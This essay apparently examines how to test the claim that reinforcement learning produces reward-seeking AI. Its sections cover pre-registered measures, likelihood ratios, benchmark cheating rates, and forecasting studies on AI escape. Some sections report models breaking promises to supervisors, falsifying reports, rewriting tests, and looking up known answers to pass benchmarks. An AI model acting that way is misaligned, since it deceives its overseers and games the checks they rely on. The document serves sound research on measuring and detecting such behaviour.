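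With so many measures available, a defender can nearly always find one by which a well-behaved system is still far from the limit, and a critic can find another by which it is already close. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the measure beforehand. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to identify when exploitation began in noisy training runs. The researchers required two signals to cross their thresholds together: the gap between the flawed score and a clean one, and how common the shortcut was among high-scoring outputs. They specified 12 pairs of thresholds in advance, found the onset for each pair, and took the most frequent answer, with ties going to the earlier step. A critic could still object to the thresholds, but could not claim that the researchers picked them to suit the result.

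### Whether errors grow more systematic

Optimization-limit arguments often come with a picture of AI systems turning into ever more coherent optimizers, so that when a capable system fails, it fails by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether errors are moving in that direction. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

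Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. Incoherence is defined as variance divided by total error. A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

On programming tasks, for instance, they recorded which tests the model's code passed in each of 30 runs. Suppose the code passes one test in 27 runs and fails in 3. The error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so the incoherence is 0.9. If it passes in only 3 runs, the error is 0.9, the variance is still 0.09, and the incoherence is 0.1. For a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that gets better at the test is scored as more incoherent. This makes comparisons between strong and weak models hard to interpret.

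The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, general knowledge, 500 programming problems and questions about AI safety. The most consistent result was that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split each question's attempts at their median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

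The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more systematic. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. In a survey about 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models, one group of people ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but this is mainly evidence about people's opinions.

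*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the abstract stresses the cases where larger models were more incoherent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The critique also objects to the word "incoherence" because a model with tiny errors could score close to 1 while being extremely good at achieving its goals. Members of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their claims about alignment went too far. Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary, which now describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, but they stand by the result about length.

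A different weakness of that result is that the extra scatter may come from the questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it. This fits one of the study's own findings, that incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. Long reasoning therefore goes with scattered errors, but making a model reason for longer doesn't seem to cause them.

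Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, whereas long reasoning increased it. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 1/32 and leaves the bias unchanged, so if a model's error was half bias and half variance, its incoherence would drop from 50% to 3%. Whether errors grow more systematic with "more optimization" therefore depends on the kind of optimization.

The study counts against the simple premise that errors always become more systematic as models become more capable. It is much weaker evidence about whether flawed rewards produce systems that pursue reward. The researchers believe their tasks had well-specified targets, and they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve if the targets were badly specified. The models also date from summer 2025, and no defender of the coherent-optimizer picture had agreed beforehand to be judged by this measure.

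### When "not yet" expires

A defender can avoid that last problem by choosing the measure before the test. Each measure works only if certain other things stay the same, so the defender has to name those in the forecast too. The expiry values below are invented.

| Measure | What must stay fixed | Example of an expiry value |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Starting model, grader and recipe | Step 5,000 |
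| Computing power | Recipe and mix of tasks | Ten times what the developer's last model used |
| Divergence from the starting model | Training method, model family and quality of the grader | 50 nats |
| Best-of-n selection | Model and grader | n = 60,000 |
| Shortfall from the maximum | The tests, and the best honest score on them | One point below the maximum |

Most of these things stay fixed when researchers compare checkpoints from a single training run, as they have done with o3. Models from different companies differ in almost all of them, so computing power is probably the best available measure for those comparisons, and forecasts based on it should have a wide margin of error.

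The value has to be one that somebody will reach. If a defender sets it at a million times today's computing power, the prediction can't be refuted for decades. A defender who is unsure where the behaviour will begin can give several values with a probability for each, such as 30% by ten times today's computing power and 60% by a hundred times. A critic who says that present systems are close enough to the limit to count as a fair test should give the same information.

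Someone can defend a failed prediction by saying the system is "not yet near the limit" only if they stated, before the result, which measure of optimization they meant and the value past which this defense no longer applies. If the system is below that value, the prediction is still open. If the system has passed it, the scorer should record a miss. If they never named a value, they can name one now, but only for the next prediction.

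## Choosing observations that could count against the argument

A scorer can't record a miss until a system reaches the value at which "not yet" is no longer a valid defense of the prediction, but a lack of early signs before then may already be weak evidence against the argument. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the signs were if the argument is right and how likely they were if it is wrong.

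The likelihood ratio expresses that comparison. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however impressive the observation looks.

### What "not yet" costs

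Suppose a defender thinks that, if the argument is right, there was a 5% chance that someone would have reported catching a model pursuing reward by now. If the rival is right, there was still a 1% chance of such a report, perhaps from a flawed experiment. A report is then five times as likely under the argument as under the rival, so someone who starts at even odds would move to 5 to 1, or about 83% belief in the argument. The absence of a report is 95/99 times as likely, which lowers their belief by about one percentage point, to 49%. "Not yet" is therefore a fair reply from a defender who really did give a report only a 5% chance by now.

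It costs much more if the defender had expected the behaviour. The table keeps the rival's figure at 1%.

| Chance of a report by now, if the argument is right | Belief after a report | Belief after no report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 49% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |

A defender has to pick one row and use it for both outcomes. It is tempting to say 50% when a report appears, which takes belief to 98%, and 5% when none does, which leaves it at 49%. If 50% were the right figure, someone who did this would end up at 61% on average, having started at 50%, so they could expect to become more confident before seeing any evidence. Consistent updating never allows this. For any hypothesis H and observation E:

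P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H)

The two products are the probability that H is true and E happens, and the probability that H is true and E doesn't happen. Together they cover every way for H to be true. In the 5% row, for example, there is a 3% chance of moving to 83% and a 97% chance of moving to 49%, which averages to 50%. Evidence can raise or lower a belief, but the expected change is zero, so anyone who expects next year's results to make them more confident on average should be more confident now.

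Small reductions in belief also add up. Suppose each of ten years has a separate 5% chance of bringing a report if the argument is right, and a 1% chance if the rival is right. Ten years without a report would then lower belief in the argument from 50% to about 40%.

A lack of reports is weaker evidence if few people have looked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the behaviour exists by now, but existing tests would catch it only one time in five. The chance of a report is 10%, and not seeing a report lowers belief to 48% rather than 34%.

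Critics face a similar problem when they answer any report of a model chasing reward by saying that it is imitating stories about AI. If such stories make a report 25% likely even when the argument is wrong, then in the 50% row a report raises belief in the argument only to 67%. But the absence of a report now lowers belief only to 40%, because critics no longer have a theory under which reports would be surprising.

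### Four explanations for the same good score

The ratio also depends on the choice of rival. Suppose a model trained by reinforcement learning writes a program that passes all its tests. At least four explanations are available:

- It pursues reward, and expects the grader to score a working program highly.
- It pursues task completion, whatever anyone thinks of the result.
- It follows its developers' intent, and the developers want a working program.
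- It seeks the grader's approval for some further end, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, all four hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. Cheating on tests is also weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can cheat without any notion of reward.

A well-known experiment with a game-playing agent had the same difficulty. The agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. Watching it collect more coins in the usual place could not have revealed this, because running right and seeking the coin look the same until the coin is moved.

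### An experiment that moves the coin

For a language model, the equivalent of moving the coin is giving it reason to believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published an experiment of this kind in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a short account of it, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is the full paper.

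The researchers continued training each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides, written as though the grader really had certain preferences. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, since the model might copy that behaviour. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because capable models tend to recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users against the grader described in the prompt because it thought graders would reward this choice, so it looked loyal to users when it was trying to please graders.

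Early attempts that instilled one preference at a time failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew what the test should find. But when the documents taught this model that a European law favoured a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's favourite style may be assuming that users like it too.

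The final method therefore instils two opposing preferences and compares two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the developers prefer its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that sides with the grader, and negative for one that sides with the developers.

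Most of the tests used three choices of Python style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional EU law, which they expected to have little influence. As a control, they also set those three against one another to check whether later versions of a model had just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. They matched the amount of text about each party to within about 500 tokens (word fragments) out of ten million.

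To check that the method could detect a real preference, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party (the grader, the users or the leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean toward the grader. That is plausible, but it means that a positive gap in a single model is weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training.

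### How o3 changed during training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against all three opponents. The gaps in the control comparisons changed much less.

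The most striking result comes from a test of honesty. The model can finish a coding task only with a certain editing tool, and it can get the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The rates below are the share of about 300 attempts in which the model made the promise and then broke it. The first four rows show what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

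| | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Pursues task completion | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
| Follows developers' intent | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Seeks approval for a further end | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
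| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A model that cared only about finishing would have broken the promise in both conditions, and a model that followed the leadership would have had the higher rate in the second condition. So the late checkpoint is strong evidence against both explanations, at least for this task. It doesn't distinguish pursuing reward from seeking approval for a further end, which Højmark and colleagues deliberately count together. Testing that would require a grader that the model believes can no longer affect it. A model that wanted approval only to avoid modification would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

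The late checkpoint of o3 already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. After that, it usually kept its word and left the task unfinished, although the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. Both groups of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, probably because they mention honesty so often. A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

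### Models that had learned to rewrite their tests

The researchers also tested two models from Redwood Research, which had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to get reward by changing the test files. These models provided an independent check on the method because none of the invented documents mentioned changing tests. On the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its training had affected Kimi less.

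The gpt-oss-120b result suggests that learning to rewrite tests can make a model more responsive to its grader in unrelated matters. The effect did not appear in Kimi's promise-keeping test, where its grader gaps on coding style were smaller than before or negative, although these estimates were very uncertain because Kimi almost never used one of the styles.

### How far to trust the trend

The results vary a lot between tasks, which the average doesn't show. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calculates, for each set of tasks, the probability that the grader gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

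| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Promise-keeping | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Ethical dilemmas with code | 17% | 89% | 100% |
| Longer programming exercises | 66% | 81% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 sets | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All of these rows measure coding style, including the one on promise-keeping. In the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. A prediction that the gap would grow on average would count as a hit, but a prediction that it would grow in every kind of task would have some misses.

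The figures of 100% are also less conclusive than they look, because they account for random variation in the model's answers but not for variation between training runs. Each rate comes from a single round of training on the documents. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within about 6 points of each other, but the five runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents. The gap in one control comparison, users against EU law, also had a 98% probability of having grown, though by far less than the grader gaps.

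The most serious alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at recalling the documents. In ten sets of tasks, it mentioned the instilled preferences in about 11% of the longest fifth of its chains of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. But on those ten sets, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so it can't rule out better recall as the explanation. The results of other checks were more favorable to the argument. The gap still grew when the researchers compared chains of reasoning of similar length, and the late checkpoint did not find the documents about the grader any more believable, relative to the other documents, than the early one did.

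The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but did not run this test. If "grader" is just a concept closely related to programming, a better programmer might respond to it more strongly without caring about reward. The style guide is even more closely related to programming, so that explanation would be hard to apply to a late checkpoint that preferred the grader to the guide.

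The trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and before safety training. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might teach the model that graders now reward honesty. The two would look the same until the model came to believe that graders reward something else. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked. With a new model, they say, they couldn't tell whether a gap of zero meant no reward-seeking or a poor set-up. A defender could use that uncertainty to dismiss any unwelcome result, so a fair test needs a check that both sides accept beforehand. The obvious check is to train a copy of the same model to do whatever its grader rewards, and confirm that the method detects this. If it does, a gap of zero in the original model is evidence against reward-seeking.

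### What each result would be worth

Suppose the argument is that more reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to side with their graders against their developers. The rival hypothesis is that it makes them better at tasks without changing that inclination. The next table gives rough likelihood ratios for some possible observations. The probabilities are illustrative judgements, and a defender and a critic would have to agree on their own set of probabilities before seeing the results.

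| Observation | Probability if the argument is right | Probability if the rival is right | Ratio | Belief from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In another developer's model, the grader gap rises as reinforcement learning increases tenfold | 75% | 20% | 3.75 | 79% |
| In the same test, the gap stays flat | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 25% |
| In the same test, the gap falls | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| After ordinary safety training, the gap is close to zero | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |
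| After standard training, a model repeatedly gives up both the task and the user's wishes for a higher score | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| No such report, in a year when few people test for it | 98% | 99.5% | 0.98 | 50% |
| A new model hard-codes answers to tests | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 53% |
| A model behaves well while the grader rewards good behaviour | 99% | 99% | 1 | 50% |

The top three rows are the only possible outcomes of one test, so their probabilities add up to 100% in each column. A flat or falling trend would count against the argument about as strongly as a rising one would count for it. The test works only if both sides say in advance how small a change counts as flat, and if the model passes the check that uses a copy trained to please its grader.

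The researchers suggest that the gap might fall because more capable models notice that someone implanted the beliefs, and hide the behaviour that would give them away. A defender of the argument who takes this seriously should move some probability from "rises" to "falls" before the test. A fall would then count less against the argument, and a rise would count less for it.

One should also not multiply ratios from the same source. The 14 sets of tasks all use the same o3 checkpoints, so something peculiar to that run could have caused the trend in all of them. Treating the sets as independent, with a ratio of 3.75 each, would give odds of about a hundred million to one.

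The o3 result is also evidence for the argument, but nobody on either side seems to have published a probability for it beforehand. Anyone who assigns it a likelihood ratio now has to guess what they would have said in 2024, and that guess is likely to favor their own view more than a real forecast would have.

### Announcing an update before the evidence arrives

A person can avoid this guesswork by saying in advance how much each possible result would change their view. In a January 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 25% that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, meaning that they would secretly work against their developers while appearing to cooperate. He also discussed how later evidence should change that estimate.

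*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports an update after the fact. The estimated probability that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will scheme fell from about 25% to about 15%. One reason is that most of the ways current models exploit their graders don't seem to be the kind that would strongly favour schemers. The odds fell from 1:3 to about 1:6, so the author in effect judged the evidence to be roughly half as likely if those AIs will scheme as if they won't.

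Putting numbers on a change of mind is unusual and helpful, particularly when the change makes one's own concern look less urgent. But 25% is what the author "might have guessed" in 2022, so readers can't check it, and the author doesn't say how much the opposite evidence would have raised it. If that evidence had been equally likely, it should have raised the estimate to 35%, since the actual evidence lowered it to 15% and the two outcomes must average 25%. Writing down both numbers beforehand would have shown whether the author was prepared to move up. The author adds that these considerations have little bearing on vastly superhuman AIs, so the update has limited relevance to predictions from the limit of optimization.

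### Looking for questions that divide the two sides

The most thorough search for observations that might settle a dispute about AI concerned extinction rather than reward. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants looked for questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

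The study rated questions in two ways. One was value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their own estimate, in either direction. For instance, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 20%, as they must, but either answer would change her estimate. Sceptics can expect less movement. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since a larger chance would put their average above 0.1%.

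A question's value of discrimination is how much closer its answer is expected to bring two people's views. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%.

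In one pair, Yael, who was worried, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%. She would raise that to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance at 0.2% and would hardly move either way. Yael thought a positive finding 31.5% likely, so she expected her estimate to stay the same on average. Blake thought it 15% likely, which implies that Yael's estimate should fall to about 21% on average. Each side can expect the other to move closer only because they disagree about how likely the finding is.

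Using a compromise between the two probabilities, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between Blake and Yael. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points. Nearly all the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. The question is useful because she had said in advance how much that result would lower her concern.

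Some of the questions that did badly are just as instructive. One asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models adopting subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any goal. This is close to what the power-seeking theorems are supposed to predict, yet the median participant in both groups would not have changed their estimate at all. One said such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and another that everything depended on who was judging. A question about whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates would probably drive the groups further apart, since only the worried group would take any notice. (The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is evidence about AI only at second hand.)

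The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, suggests a reason why no question closed much of the gap. If a single answer could settle a large disagreement, and the two sides agreed on how likely each answer was, they would already disagree less. Several questions together might close more of the gap, but the study didn't test how people would respond to combinations. The institute has separately tried "conditional trees", which arrange questions in sequence so that each is about what would follow from an earlier answer.

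Accuracy on short-term questions has not favoured either side so far. An earlier tournament with 169 participants showed the same split between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, though many of those questions were about other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, includes questions about smaller harms from AI and losses from cybercrime. Those questions should have answers sooner, but people can cause such harm by misusing an obedient model, so the answers would reveal little about how training affects a model's aims.

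A dispute about reward-seeking should be easier to narrow than one about extinction, because researchers can run the relevant test within a year or two. Suppose a defender gives the argument an 80% chance of being right and a critic gives it 20%, and both accept the probabilities above for a rising, flat or falling grader gap. If the gap rises, the defender moves to 94% and the critic to 48%. If it stays flat, they move to 57% and 8%, and if it falls, to 50% and 6%. If we weight these outcomes by the average of their two forecasts, the distance between them should shrink from 60 points to about 47, so one experiment would remove more than a fifth of their disagreement. The hard part is getting both of them to agree to the probabilities before the experiment.

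## Gathering the record without picking the hits

Two sides can agree on probabilities beforehand only for experiments that nobody has run yet. Most of the existing evidence comes from experiments run for other purposes, and a scorer has to decide which to include. That choice can mislead even if every result is accurate. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments on systems with nothing wrong with them, and each experiment has a 5% chance of producing a striking result by luck. About 50 will produce one, and a list of only those 50 would be long and alarming.

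The list of 50 striking results means little because it came from 1,000 experiments, and luck alone would nearly always produce between 35 and 65 from that many. If there had been only 100 experiments, luck would have produced about five, and 50 would be overwhelming evidence that luck was not the only cause.

Counting everything in print doesn't fully solve the problem, because dull results are harder to publish. If researchers publish all 50 hits but only one in five of the 950 dull results, a careful reader will find 50 hits in 240 experiments, or 21%, which is about four times the true rate of 5%.

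### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna has kept the best-known list of specification gaming examples since April 2018. It started with 30 examples, mostly from earlier lists. Anyone can submit an example through a form, and Krakovna checks that it fits the definition. By 2023 the list had more than 70 examples, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023).

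The list contains only positive examples, and Krakovna never meant it to give a rate. It shows that specification gaming occurs in many kinds of system, which refutes the view that it is impossible or peculiar to one badly written game. Krakovna has also found the list useful for answering people who say of each example that the designers should have closed that loophole, since 50 loopholes don't all look obvious in hindsight, even if one might.

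But we can't tell from the list whether specification gaming happens in one training run in three or one in three thousand. Its growth doesn't show that the problem is getting worse either, since people have built more systems and learned where to send examples. Hadshar adds that most of the clear cases come from toy environments, so even with a complete count of them, we would learn little about AI products.

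### A procedure for collecting evidence

A scorer who wants a rate needs a different kind of record. These steps would produce one:

1. Fix the sources and dates before looking. For example, take every study that appeared in certain archives between January 2025 and November 2026, matches certain search terms, and measures how often language models cheat on tests.
2. Include null results, and ask research groups for the ones they didn't publish.
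3. Record the denominator, which is the number of cases in which the model could have cheated.
4. Count related results once. Five articles about one experiment are one result.
5. Have people classify the cases without knowing which side each answer would help.
6. Publish the exclusions, with a reason for each.

Fixing the sources first matters because a scorer who already knows the results can find a respectable reason to leave out almost any study, such as an old model, too few runs or no peer review. Each reason may be sound, but the scorer has to apply it to every study, whatever the result.

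### One model, 76% and 2.9%

Cheating on tests suits this procedure because several teams have published rates. They mostly count specification gaming, though some also count tampering with the tests or the scoring software. None of these counts directly measures a model's motives.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set based on bugs in real software projects, and on 2.9% in a similar set based on short programming puzzles. A defender of the argument could accurately quote the higher figure from this paper, and a critic could do the same with the lower one.

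The wording of the instructions made as much difference as the tasks. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On a second set of software bugs, the rate fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let the model stop and ask for human help. A cheating rate for GPT-5 is therefore meaningful only with a description of the task, the instructions and the alternatives to cheating.

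In June 2025, METR reported an even higher rate on one task, with cheating in almost 100% of attempts to make a training script run faster, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. The replication used this task because it was the easiest to cheat on, which is sensible for testing remedies but useless for estimating a typical rate. Badly specified tasks can also raise the rate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found much more cheating on programming problems whose descriptions left unclear which output the tests expected.

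METR also tried different instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints the results. The model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Every figure in the table is a multiple of five, which suggests 20 runs per prompt. If so, the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs, too few to conclude that the last request backfired.

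Whoever chooses the tasks largely determines how much cheating is found. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 tasks and found cheating in 105 of the 646 attempts, or 16%. The rate was 30.5% on tasks built around a research pipeline and 2.9% on the others. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model.

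*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports an overall cheating rate of 57.1%, ranging from 16.3% to 82.5% across types of task. These rates depend on which runs are counted. For example, the model Kimi K2.5 produced no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs and cheated in 37 of the other 79, or 46.8%. Counting the 99 idle runs as not cheating would lower its rate to 21%. For a claim about what models do when they can cheat, 79 is the better denominator, because a run in which the model didn't attempt the task is little evidence that it would decline to cheat.

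*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns against pooling such figures into one rate. It asks anyone reporting a rate to state what they counted, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how they decided what was cheating, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Many published figures include much less. For example, Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answers to a benchmark, but not how many runs these attempts came from.

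### Errors in detection

The numerator can be wrong as well. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two kinds of shortcut in 89 tasks and automatically records when a model uses one. Every recorded case is genuine, but models may find shortcuts that nobody planted, so the rates are lower bounds. AI monitors also miss cases, catching 42–65% of the cheating on the more complex tasks of Zhong and colleagues. If such a monitor raised no false alarms, a detected rate of 20% would imply a true rate of 31–48%.

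*Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports a false alarm from a project on whether models behave differently when they think they are being evaluated. OpenAI's o1 seemed to behave much worse when it thought it was in real use, which was by far the most dramatic result in the project. The researchers then read the transcripts and found a programming error in their detector. Of the 712 runs the error had affected, 676 were false positives, and o1's apparent difference disappeared when they corrected it.

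The same project had the opposite problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model learned that a harmful AI system was about to be deployed. The detector, which looked only for secret sabotage, recorded a reaction in 12% of runs, but the model had reacted in every run, usually by objecting openly in its report. The 12% can be used to estimate how often Claude sabotages other systems, but it is a badly misleading measure of whether Claude cares about the harm.

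After these corrections, the project's main finding was that models acted about the same whether they believed they were being evaluated or in real use. A colleague of the researchers found the same with three other models, and a separate paper from Google DeepMind and the research group LASR reported a similar result. A record that would have included the original o1 result has to include this null result.

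Human checking helps, but a small check can miss errors. The researchers tested their replacement classifier on 35 transcripts they hadn't used to develop it, which one person had labelled by hand. It agreed with that person on how the model had responded in all 35. But a classifier that is wrong one time in twelve would still get all 35 right about 5% of the time.

Exclusions can change a result more than any detector. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, the model could complete half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which Sol cheated:

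| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only one, readers could not have known how much the result depended on which figure it chose. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but said it changed none of its conclusions as a result. Zhong and colleagues also disclosed that they removed 8.8% of one group of altered software tests and 3.4% of another, because either the original solution or an empty one could pass them.

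### Whether abler models cheat more

Rogero's report for MIRI covers many incidents of cheating, and its list has the same limits as Krakovna's. But Rogero also reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, which matters a good deal to predictions from the limit of optimization. MIRI is well known for warning about AI, so it deserves some credit for not claiming a trend. The report is mostly accurate about the four sources it compares, but those sources measure quite different things.

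*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 study by Jain for the coding company Cursor, compared benchmark scores before and after researchers blocked access to published solutions. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1. GPT models generally lost less, and their losses did not grow in the same way. Cursor's own model lost the most, 20.7 points, which suggests that the company did not choose which results to publish to flatter its product.

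Jain also had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts without being told which had passed, a simple form of blind grading. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks, so by that count it retrieved solutions to about 55% of all tasks. Yet blocking access lowered its score by only 14.1 points, which suggests that it could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the lookup. The 63% is a fair estimate of how often it looks up the solution, while 14.1 points is closer to how much the lookups inflated its score.

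Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Newer Claude models look worse than older ones in Jain's study. The two results are consistent because Zhong and colleagues compared models from 2025 and Jain compared later ones.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that weaker models cheat more. They gave coding agents tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined those features. They measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests.

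However, an honest but mediocre programmer would also show a gap. If a program passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 38 points, whether the agent memorized the visible tests or tried and failed to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues did find deliberate exploits, but their measure doesn't separate these from incompetence. The gap also grew with the size of the task, as one would expect if larger programs are harder to get right. SpecBench is therefore not strong evidence that abler models are more honest.

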